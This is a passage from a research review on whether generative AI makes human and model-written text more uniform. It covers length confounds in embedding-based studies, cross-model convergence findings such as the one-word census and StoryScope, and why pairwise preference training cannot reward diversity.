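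They first cut 20,000 long comments to different lengths. Measured with DeBERTa, the embedding model from the earlier study, the comments had an average similarity of 0.904 when cut to their first 10 words and 0.968 when cut to their first 150. That difference is eight times the supposed effect of ChatGPT.

Real comments had changed length too. Conservative users averaged 109 words per comment in 2019 and 61 in 2022, after which the length held steady. The similarity score fell as the comments got shorter, then levelled off when their length did. The earlier analysis had extended the downward trend past 2022, so the levelling-off looked like a rise in similarity that began with ChatGPT.

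To test how much of the result could be due to length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of roughly equal length, from any group and any month. This kept the lengths but scrambled everything else, including topic, politics and date. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant under any of three embedding models.

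On Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, answers instead grew longer after ChatGPT. Answers on two large technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, seemed to become more alike by about 1.6 standard deviations, but random answers of the same lengths showed an even larger increase in similarity, of 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations. With length controlled for, no embedding model showed any homogenization on the technical sites.

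AI may still have affected these platforms, and may even be one reason the answers grew longer. But a rise in average similarity over time is poor evidence of an effect until someone has ruled out length. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measure homogenization with embeddings and judged that six of the 12 that follow texts over time were at real risk of the same error. Only four of the 19 that compare groups at one time were at such risk, and none of those four used an embedding model built to compare sentences. The evidence from the experiments is therefore stronger than the evidence for claims about whole platforms.

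The criticism does not apply directly to Sourati and colleagues, because they measure diversity by the variance of the complexity scores, which doesn't use embeddings. Liu and Shu recommend word-based measures as a check that doesn't share the weakness they found. But several of the five complexity measures depend on length for a simpler reason. Suppose two people write in the same style, one for 200 words and the other for 800. The longer text will repeat more words, so a smaller share of them will be distinct. If a model turns both into 400-word texts, their scores will be nearly equal, which would look like a loss of diversity even though the styles never differed.

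Models do seem to even out length in this way. In the data from Inoshita and colleagues, the standard deviation of essay length fell from 918 characters in the originals to about 600 under the two vaguer prompts. Sourati and colleagues left out Reddit stories of under 200 words, but the main methods they describe include no other adjustment for length. Some of the 21% to 50% could therefore come from texts ending up at similar lengths. Cutting each original and its rewrite to the same number of words before scoring them could help check this.

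### Which tasks, and for how long?

The effect varies with the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted their studies into open-ended thinking exercises, idea generation, writing and visual art. Homogenization was strongest in idea generation, where people look for answers to a defined problem such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. Defined problems probably have a few obvious answers, which a model gives to everyone. De Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence of differences among the other three categories.

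They also found a small effect in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. There were only a few of these comparisons, and changes in length can distort them, at least for the essays. The laboratory results are better evidence that AI help makes work more alike.

How people use AI probably matters at least as much as the task. The clearest losses of variety come when the model supplies the premise or rewrites the whole text and the person accepts the result. People's writing stays more varied when they bring their own plan or make the final changes themselves. They also need a reason to make that effort, such as the pay for originality that Jo and Raghavan offered.

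There is less evidence on whether the effect outlasts the use of AI. Some of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled gave participants a new creative task after they had stopped using AI, and their work on that task was still more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this finding preliminary because few studies have tested it. They compare it to *fixation*, a well-known effect in which people who have seen an example find it hard to come up with something different. Fixation on a recent example might wear off by the next day. A lasting change in how people come up with ideas would be more serious, but to detect one, researchers would need to follow people for months and test them without AI.

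## How alike are the texts that models write on their own?

The experiments with writers suggest that models keep offering different people the same things, since users would have little reason to converge if a model offered each of them something different. Researchers can check this without writers by asking many models the same question many times and measuring how much the answers differ.

In the best-known check of this kind, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. For each model and prompt, they averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of the model's 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the two models compared. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China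 and the United States, scored 0.81.

Some answers shared whole phrases. When the prompt asked for a description of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. The paper's opening example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers to it from 25 models on a flat map, and wrote in their original text that the answers formed "just two primary clusters", one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

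### What does a similarity of 0.8 mean?

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity of answers to different prompts, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. One pair of such answers might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any writers answering the same prompt would score higher than that just by staying on topic.

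A more demanding comparison uses pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues built such pairs from the original answers of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. For 50 prompts, they used an algorithm to group the answers by their embeddings, then paired answers from different groups. This is slightly circular, because the similarity scores come from the same embeddings. So for 15 prompts they also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, name the core idea of each answer. Both methods gave the typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 mentioned earlier. The share of pairs that passed the 0.8 threshold was 32% with the first method and 20% with the second, so a high score is weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

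Some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, which is 1.9 or 3.1 times the share of different-idea pairs, depending on the method. The 61.2% comes from a run with min-p, a way of drawing tokens designed to increase variety, and the share under ordinary settings was at least as high. But the 61.2% describes pairs from a single model, and the different-idea pairs seem to come from a mixture of models. Two answers from one model may score higher because they share its habits of phrasing and layout. Those habits barely affect the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts (0.111 within a model and 0.109 across models), but nobody has measured how much they matter when the topic is the same.

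Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, which is the more serious gap. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a crowd of people might favour the comparison too, in which case the models would only be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot on three prompts, but discarded the results because they suspected that AI had written most of their paid participants' answers.

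Another of the original measurements has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. If each model's answers resembled only one another, the count would be one. If the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them, it would be about 22, by Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate. It's hard to say whether eight is a lot without knowing the count for 25 independent writers.

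### How many metaphors for time?

Schaeffer and colleagues collected their own answers to the time prompt from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, most of them newer. A river featured in 80.5% of these answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They then labelled 2,150 of the original answers in the same way. A river appeared in 90.2% of those, followed by a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The rest used dozens of rarer comparisons.

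The second cluster came at least partly from the map. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, the two dimensions of such a map captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Three methods that group answers using many more dimensions almost always found more than two groups in both sets of answers.

This correction doesn't make the models look any more varied on this prompt. If two people each received a random answer from the original pool, the chance that both would get a river is about 81%. Two equal clusters would have been considerably more diverse. But time is an unusually repetitive topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 others, including love, travel and the internet, and time was the least varied of the twelve when they looked at each model separately. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify,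 and the effective number of ideas was 3.3. That is still quite repetitive for 750 answers per topic, but much less so than the answers about time suggest.

Jiang and colleagues softened both claims in an October 2026 revision of their paper. They now describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale of similarity scores and "not a matched baseline". The map's caption now calls the two clusters "two visually prominent regions", though the main text still refers to two primary visual clusters. They originally called for solutions in how developers train models, but now present training as one remedy among several. They still report the same similarity scores and conclude that models show a pronounced hivemind effect.

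### Models and people on creativity tests

*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) did collect human answers, though for simpler tasks. It compared 102 people with seven models from seven companies, and PNAS Nexus published it in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. The people and the models all took three standard tests. In the alternative uses test, participants list creative uses for an object such as a fork or a pair of trousers. In forward flow, they start from a word such as "snow" and give the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to 20 times. In the divergent association task, which Doshi and Hauser used to sort their writers, participants list ten unrelated words.

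Wenger and Kenett scored originality by how much each answer differed in meaning from the prompt or, for the list of unrelated words, how much the words differed from one another. They then turned each complete answer into an embedding and measured the distance between the answers of every two people and of every two models.

| Test | Originality, people | Originality, models | Distance between people | Distance between models |
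|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.459 |
| Forward flow | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.835 | 0.534 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.753 | 0.801 | 0.819 | 0.665 |

The models were about as original as the people, slightly ahead on two tests and behind on the third. But the models' answers were much more alike than the people's, by 2.2, 2.0 and 1.4 standard deviations. The pooled effect of AI help on the similarity of people's work was about 0.33. The comparison is rough because the studies measure spread in different ways, but a smaller effect makes sense if people who use AI add a good deal of their own material.

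Length could again explain part of this. At first, the models described their uses for an object in more words than people did, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the request until the lengths roughly matched. The gap shrank to 1.1 standard deviations when they counted only single-word uses, which suggests that the form of the answers had contributed to it. These checks seem to address the length of each use but not the number of uses in a list, which could also affect the score. The unrelated-words test controls for length best because everyone gives exactly ten words.

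The participants came from Prolific, and some may have used AI, which would make people's answers more alike and hide part of the difference between people and models. Wenger and Kenett therefore looked at answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common, and found that they were broadly as varied as the Prolific answers.

Models from different companies gave answers about as similar as those from one company's models. On the alternative uses test, answers from five versions of Meta's Llama were on average 0.441 apart, and answers from seven models made by different companies were 0.445 apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling the models to be bold and original and that they could win $200 raised the distance from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 between people. Even telling them to be bland and soulless raised it slightly,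 to 0.492.

### The one-word census

The doubts about embeddings don't apply to one-word answers, which are either the same or different. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models from more than 20 developers 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. When the request was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

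Some categories were less lopsided. The most common answer made up at least 80% of responses in 28 of the 96 categories, and its median share was 58%. Honesty, the most common virtue, had only 23%. The one-word limit doesn't seem to cause the agreement. When Parikh dropped it, oak was still the most common tree, with 95%, although the most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, whose name is awkward to give in one word.

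The models' favourite was the most common word in ordinary text in only 14 categories, so word frequency alone doesn't seem to explain their choices. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92% of the 828 vegetables were carrots and only four were potatoes.

Models that avoid the most common answer tend to choose the same alternative. Of the condiments that weren't ketchup, 91% were mustard, and of the inventors who weren't Edison, 95% were Tesla. When 44 models in an earlier round were asked for an unusual fruit, 78% of their answers were durian or rambutan. As Parikh points out, someone who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution.

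Psychologists have long asked people to list members of categories like these, so Parikh could compare the models' answers with the first answers American students gave around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students named oak first. For fruit, 14% named orange first, and the models gave that answer three times in 828.

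This comparison isn't quite fair, because each model answered eight times and only each student's first answer counted. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full student data. The result was even more lopsided, with an effective number of answers of 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

The students were also a narrow group, which shows in one of the exceptions. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. A sample of people from many countries would probably have been more varied, which would widen the gap between people and models. The students were also making longer lists, and may have put the obvious items first and the odd ones later. If so, a single first answer understates how varied people can be.

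It does little harm if every chatbot names an oak. The census is useful mainly because it shows, without relying on embeddings, that models agree strongly with each other and differ clearly from people. It doesn't show how much this agreement carries over to a long text, in which a model makes thousands of choices and could still write something new.

### Do the plots repeat too?

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, looked for repetition in plots. They gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Kafka, in which a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. In Kafka's ending the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman recommended the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 used a bakery as a landmark. Each of these would be a sensible continuation on its own.

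To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story into short segments. At each cut, they gave a model the story up to that point and drew 20 new continuations. GPT-4 then judged whether each continuation contained something similar to the later segments of the original story, ignoring details such as names. A segment scores low if similar content appears in many continuations, and lower still if it appears when the model has seen only a little of the story. In a check on 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's judgments correlated with people's at 0.85, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity, which apparently misses a lot about plots.

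Xu and colleagues applied the method to stories by people, GPT-4 and Llama 3, using 50 story prompts from Reddit and 50 summaries of television episodes. The human stories scored much higher. Llama 3's stories scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher when GPT-4 supplied the continuations instead of Llama 3, while the gap to human stories was more than 6 points. So the two models repeated each other's plots almost as much as their own.

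This is good evidence that models reuse plot elements, but weaker evidence about how varied people are. Models wrote all the continuations, so a human story scores high if models wouldn't have produced its plot, even if a hundred other people would have. A proper human baseline would need many people to continue the same story. Kafka is also a hard standard, since most people asked to finish his story would probably have the policeman give directions too.

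In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared many more stories. They started with 10,272 published short stories and had a model work out a writing prompt from each. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote a story for every prompt. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also described all 61,608 stories, including its own, by 304 features, such as whether the plot jumps back and forth in time.

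The models shared many habits. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones, and 79% of AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of human stories. The AI stories conveyed emotion through bodily sensations 81% of the time, compared with 38% for human stories. When Russell and colleagues treated the features as coordinates, even the two most different models were closer to each other, on average, than any model was to the human writers. The human stories also varied more, lying 22% further from their own average than a typical model's stories did from theirs.

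The spread is more informative than the distance between people and models, because Russell and colleagues had asked a model to propose features that would tell the sources apart, which made some distance inevitable. They also report that the human story was the rarest of the six versions 57.8% of the time. But AI stories outnumbered human ones five to one, so a human story would have had fewer close neighbours in any case.

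The human writers also chose their own premises, while the models did not, because the prompts were drawn from the writers' finished stories. Stories may also look alike because the prompt dictates some of their features. If a prompt asks for a child narrator, every model that follows it will supply one. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) examines a way to identify the features that a prompt affects, and compares StoryScope's automatic values with the coding done by the paper's author.

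Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give a model the beginning of a real story and compare its continuation with the author's. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the open model OLMo 32B and stories from The New Yorker, a writing workshop and a free website where anyone can publish. The human endings differed considerably in style from source to source, and those from The New Yorker stood apart from the rest. In the fully trained model's endings, more than 90% of this difference between sources disappeared. The model had read at least 40% of each story before continuing it, so it had plenty of the original style to imitate.

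### Are models becoming more alike?

Most of these studies looked at models from one period. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the alternative uses test and Jiang and colleagues' 100 prompts, and compared only models from different companies and similar dates. The average distance between models fell from about 0.50 among the oldest to below 0.40 among the newest on the alternative uses test, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the 100 prompts.

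To keep companies with many models from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a few models, but it doesn't test whether the measure is sound. The researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as a single text and did not control for length. If newer models write longer lists, the added length would raise their similarity, the same problem that misled the earlier research on Reddit comments. The decline on the 100 prompts is also very small. Newer models may well have converged on the alternative uses test, but repeating the analysis with lists of equal length would make the case much stronger.

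The census avoids the length problem and finds a less consistent pattern. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given all the other models' answers. Each extra bit in the score means a model's answers were, on average, half as common among the others. Within the product lines of six large developers, newer models tended to give less surprising answers. But the trend was no longer distinguishable from chance when Parikh separated small, fast models from large ones.

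Model families also changed differently across releases. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional. Claude did too at first, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, meaning the most conventional, of all 105 models, at 1.00. Some later Claude versions moved away from the consensus. Claude Fable 5, which scored 1.76, chose gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while most models chose cheddar. Others, such as Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.35, stayed close to the consensus.

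Any trend towards convention may be partly because many newer models reason before they answer. Parikh tested 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on. Their average score was 1.54 with reasoning and 2.10 without it. If the same holds for longer texts, part of any convergence over time could come from a setting that developers and users can change.

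## Why can a comparison of two texts not register the loss?

Developers compare and train models largely by asking judges which of two answers is better. These many comparisons haven't exposed as much repetition as the tests suggest. The reason is arithmetical and would hold even if every judge were a perceptive reader with unlimited time. But it depends on an assumption about what influences the judge, and that assumption can fail.

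### The argument in four steps

Suppose developers score a model on one prompt by how often its answers beat those of a fixed opponent, such as last year's version.

1. The judge's choice depends only on the prompt and the two texts shown. Write *P(y ≻ z)* for the probability that a judge prefers text *y* to text *z*. This number stays the same whatever else the model might have written.
2. A policy's win rate is therefore an average over its texts. Let *w(y)* be the chance that *y* beats a text drawn at random from the opponent. If the policy π writes *y* with probability π(*y*), its win rate is *W*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *w(y)*. This formula is linear in the probabilities, so a policy that tosses a coin and then follows one of two other policies has a win rate exactly halfway between theirs.
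3. Diversity isn't linear. A policy that always writes story *s* produces one story, and so does a policy that always writes story *t*. The coin-toss mixture produces two, so its effective number is 2, not the average of 1 and 1.
4. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it. The mixture of *s* and *t* therefore never wins more often than the better story would on its own. More generally, no policy has a win rate above the highest *w(y)*, and a policy that writes the text with the highest *w(y)* every time reaches it.

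*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines preference between two policies the same way, as the expected result of comparing one text from each. This win rate is well defined even if the judges don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out. The argument also covers average ratings and average reward-model scores, which are weighted sums of the same form. A better analysis of the same judgments probably wouldn't help either. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that pairwise data can justify.

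Sets A and B show how little the win rate reveals. Set A's stories rate 6 and have ten different premises. Set B's stories rate 7, but eight of the ten share a premise. Suppose the opponent's stories all rate 6, a one-point lead wins 73% of comparisons (as it would if rating points were Bradley–Terry rewards), and no premise appears in both sets.

| Policy | Effective number of premises | Win rate |
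|---|---|---|
| A random story from Set A | 10 | 50% |
| The same story from Set A every time | 1 | 50% |
| A random story from Set B | 1.9 | 73% |
| The same story from Set B every time | 1 | 73% |
| Set A or Set B, on the toss of a coin | 8.7 | 62% |

A developer could throw away nine of the ten stories in either set, and the win rate wouldn't change. Adding Set A's premises to Set B's makes the policy far more varied and lowers its win rate by 11 points. This is how the trained models Karouzos and colleagues tested could win more than 97% of comparisons while writing fewer kinds of story.

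The argument shows that a win rate never favours variety, but it doesn't show that variety always lowers the win rate. If several texts tie for the highest *w(y)*, any mixture of them does as well as one alone. But near-ties don't preserve variety. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives an example with three answers, where people like two almost equally and strongly dislike the third. A policy that only maximizes reward gives the slightly better answer every time, so the runner-up disappears along with the bad one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training tends to break even exact ties, because the answer that happens to be more common gets larger updates. Their claim is about the path that training takes, not about which policy scores highest at the end.

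### Judges who have seen it before

Judges respond to more than the prompt and the two texts. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review decades of evidence that people often make up their preferences on the spot, and that the order, wording and context of a question can change the answer. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) When the researchers left the least consistent raters out of existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

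Influences like these don't undermine the argument as long as they are unrelated to the model's other outputs. If judges are sharper in the morning than in the afternoon, *w(y)* is an average over sharp and tired judges, and the remaining steps still follow. The first step only has to assume that a text's chance of winning doesn't depend on how often the model writes that text or any other.

A reader with long experience of one model may not meet even this weaker condition. Suppose the premise shared by eight of Set B's stories is a lighthouse keeper who gets letters from the future, and experienced readers are so tired of it that they take two points off each story. Those eight stories then count as 5s, and each wins only 27% of comparisons. Set B's win rate falls to 36%, below Set A's 50%. The common claim that pairwise judgments can't penalize sameness is therefore too strong, because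 these readers marked the repetitive set down without ever seeing two stories from the same set.

But a developer can still maximize these readers' approval by repeating one story. Two stories in Set B have other premises and still rate 7. A policy that writes one of them every time wins 73% of comparisons, exactly what the lighthouse keeper used to win. The readers' experience has changed the values of *w(y)*, but each text still has one fixed value, so a single text still scores highest. The readers have penalized a particular cliché, and another can take its place. In the one-word census, when models didn't name ketchup as their condiment, they nearly always named mustard, which suggests that they replace one common answer with another in much the same way.

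It would be different if the readers' memory kept up with the model. Imagine a reader who has just gone through a large sample of the policy's stories and takes off three points times the share of the sample that has the same premise. If *p* is the share of each premise, the policy's average score is then

average quality − 3 Σ *p*².

The sum Σ *p*² is the chance that two random stories from the policy share a premise. It is 0.10 for Set A and 0.66 for Set B, so Set A scores 5.7 and Set B about 5.0. A policy that repeats one story from Set B every time scores only 4. The score is no longer linear, because a premise is worth less the more often the policy uses it, so variety now raises the score.

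Hiring experienced readers wouldn't be enough to produce this effect. They would have to keep sampling the current policy, and their fatigue would have to keep pace with its changes. If developers collected new judgments only once per release, each release might drop the previous one's favourite premise and settle on another. Everyone who used the model in the same month would then see the same premise, even though someone who followed it for years would see many.

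If a text's chance of winning doesn't depend on what else the model writes, a policy that varies its texts can't have a higher win rate against a fixed opponent than one that always writes the single best text.

We mostly don't know how often real judges break that condition. Nobody seems to have had people judge a long series of texts from one model and checked whether the recurring premises start to lose. The evaluators in the short-story experiment read only six stories each, from a mixture of conditions. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by AI, and some received feedback on their guesses about which was which. With or without feedback, people found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. This hints that learning to recognize AI writing doesn't put people off it, though readers can find a text easy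 to read and still find it stale.

Expertise does change verdicts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) cites studies in which ordinary readers preferred AI texts even to Shakespeare, while critics ranked stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. But a critic who knows literature well doesn't necessarily know what a particular model wrote for everyone else. Replacing lay judges with critics gives each text a different *w(y)*, probably a better one, but a single text still has the highest.

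### Comparing a model with itself

In much of preference training, the model being trained writes both texts, so a judge may well be comparing two stories about the lighthouse keeper. The repetition seems like it should be noticeable in that comparison.

The win rate can't show the loss because every policy beats itself exactly half the time, whether it produces Set A or Set B. Training depends on which individual texts gain probability, and *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) works this out for a method that draws several answers from the policy and compares each with the others. On average, the update moves the policy in the direction that most improves the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. The opponent is therefore fixed within each step, and the four-step argument applies. Judging the answers as a group doesn't change this, since each answer only gets credit for the comparisons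 it wins.

A developer can learn something from comparing two lighthouse stories, such as which ending readers prefer. But picking one doesn't let the judge say that a single lighthouse story would have been enough.

Letting judges declare a tie would not reliably show that two texts are alike. Near-copies should often tie, but the usual way of handling ties, which Halpern and colleagues mention, gives each text half a win and so discards any hint that the texts were alike. A developer could count the ties instead, but two completely different stories also tie if they are equally good. Judges would have to answer a separate question about whether the two texts were really the same story, and that question is about a small set of texts, not about which text is better.

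Asking evaluators about novelty doesn't solve the problem either. Doshi and Hauser's evaluators gave higher novelty ratings to the stories that turned out to be more alike. An average of novelty ratings is also linear, like any other average of ratings, so the policy that scores highest is to give everyone the single most novel story.

### When readers disagree

The calculations so far assume that all readers have the same taste. If some people like sea stories and others like ghost stories, one might expect a model trained on their combined judgments to write both.

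Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealized conditions, standard reward training produces a model that ranks texts by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random person prefers the text to a random alternative. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that, without the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the trained policy picks the text with the highest Borda score. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell calculate in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) that, even with a penalty of typical strength, if 80% of people prefer one answer, the policy gives the minority's answer only about one time in a million. Halpern and colleagues add that ranking by Borda score tends to favour a bland text that nobody much minds over a distinctive one that some people love and others hate.

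Adding a near-copy of a text to the comparison can even raise the original's score. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) imagine five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. With only red and blue on offer, blue wins by three to two. Once green is added, red wins seven individual comparisons and blue wins six, so red has the higher Borda score. Everyone ranks green just below red, as they might rank a slightly worse version of the same story, and red's five wins over green put it ahead of blue. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to texts with many near-copies. This stops near-copies from distorting the scores, but it still scores each text separately, so it doesn't reward variety itself.

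Majority preferences can also be circular. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no colour beats both of the others by majority.

In this situation, a mixture can be the best policy in one specific sense. A policy that always answers red wins two thirds of the time against blue but only one third against green. A policy that picks each colour a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent at all. Voting theorists call such a mixture a *maximal lottery*. *Nash learning from human feedback* is a training method built on the same idea. It looks for the policy with the best result against whichever opponent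 suits it worst:

max over π of min over π′ of *P*(π ≻ π′).

This is consistent with the four-step argument, which assumed a fixed opponent. If the opponent always answers red, a policy that always answers green wins two thirds of the time and the even mixture only half. The mixture scores higher under the Nash objective because that objective takes the minimum over all possible opponents, and a minimum of linear scores is not linear.

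Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the Nash solution is a mixture if and only if no response beats every other by majority. If there are no tied votes, the mixture contains at least three responses. They also argue that such an overall winner is unlikely. When people's rankings are drawn at random from a model in which no response has an overwhelming advantage, the chance of an overall winner shrinks towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three raters, it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

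That result keeps the number of raters fixed while the list of responses gets longer. If the list stays fixed and the number of raters grows, the same random model almost always produces an overall winner, the response with the largest built-in advantage. The theorem can't establish whether real judgments of stories or essays often go in circles, which would take data.

Even when Nash learning produces a mixture, it does so because readers disagree, not because they want variety. Suppose all readers agree on the best story in Sets A and B, but would rather own a varied anthology than ten copies of that story. That story wins every comparison, so the Nash solution is to produce it every time. The readers' unanimous wish for variety has no effect because they cannot express it by comparing two stories.

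Ordinary disagreement isn't enough to produce a mixture either. If 60% of readers prefer one of two stories and 40% prefer the other, the majority's story gets all the probability. Even when a mixture does arise, it doesn't have to be varied. The three texts in a cycle could all be about the lighthouse keeper and differ only in their endings. The calculation uses only the votes, which don't measure how different the texts are.

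Other methods try to represent disagreement in proportion. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose using several reward models, weighted so that the weighted share of models preferring one text to another matches the share of people who do. Each reward model then trains its own policy, and the system can pick a policy at random for each request, with probabilities set by the weights. If readers split 80 to 20 between two stories, the system produces both in about those proportions. This would vary what different users get, and the researchers recommend it for creative work. But the variety has to come from differences in taste, so if a thousand students all like the same essay best, even a perfectly calibrated system can give that essay to all of them.

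### Comparing whole collections

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) note in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* that a judge has to see several responses to the same prompt to assess diversity. The natural way to do this and still keep the comparison simple is to show the judge two collections of responses and ask which is better.

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples in which people prefer one group to another but have no preference between individual members. If someone asks for a random digit, 3 is no better than 5, but a list of assorted digits is clearly better than a list of sevens. If someone asks for a picture of a software engineer, a picture of a man is as good as one of a woman, but a hundred pictures of men are not as good as a hundred with a mix of men and women.

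When a judge sees two stories from each set, a set's chance of winning can depend on how its stories combine. Two stories drawn from Set B share a premise 66% of the time, compared with 10% for Set A, so a judge who dislikes repeats will mark Set B down much more often. The win rate now involves products of probabilities, such as the chance of drawing the lighthouse keeper twice, so a mixture can beat each of its components.

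Wang and colleagues trained models on comparisons between groups of outputs. For random numbers, they built about 3,000 pairs of groups in which the preferred group was spread evenly over the requested range. Depending on the method, the model trained on groups gave a more even spread on 80% or 95% of 100 test prompts than a model trained with the single-text method from which the group method was derived. They also tried to make an image generator's pictures of people at work less stereotyped. The chance that two random pictures for an occupation would differ in gender, which is at most 0.5, was 0.110 for the original model, 0.283 after training on single pictures and 0.353 after training on groups of six. For stories, models trained on groups spread their output more evenly over five genres, and a model judge gave their stories slightly higher marks for quality.

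These results show that training can use a preference between groups of texts, but not that people have such a preference, because no human judge chose the preferred groups. Wang and colleagues made those groups varied on purpose, for example by asking for stories in five named genres. Training on single texts from the same data also made the random numbers much more even than simple fine-tuning did, presumably because its preferred examples came from the same evenly spread groups. Some of the benefit therefore came from better examples rather than from comparing groups. On a general test of instruction following, training on groups had no real advantage over training on single texts when the labels were accurate.

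When people judge how diverse a collection of texts is, the quality of the texts can affect their judgment. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) asked online workers to rate the diversity of sets of responses, and they gave a low rating to a varied set of poor responses. To correct for this, the study had workers rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality. In a small study in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), people compared sets of four responses from two models for 18 prompts. They generally found the responses from the model trained for diversity more diverse, and a language model judge agreed with them on most prompts.

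The order of two texts can also bias a model judge. When *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) had a model choose the more diverse of two sets of sentences, the model picked the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was random. The paper avoided this bias by having the model score each set separately on a five-point scale and averaging five attempts.

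The wording of the question also matters. "Which collection is more diverse?" has a fairly clear answer for Sets A and B, but it leaves out that Set B's stories are better. "Which collection would you rather have?" lets the judge weigh diversity against quality. Many people might still choose Set B, but their choice would at least take the repetition into account.

The size of the set is a harder problem. The workers in the 2020 study struggled with sets of more than ten responses. Ten are enough to expose a set like B, but if a model had 100 equally common premises, ten of its stories would contain no repeated premise about 63% of the time, and most judges would find nothing wrong with them. Yet if a thousand students used that model, about ten of them would get each premise.

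## What does training on such comparisons do to a model's range?

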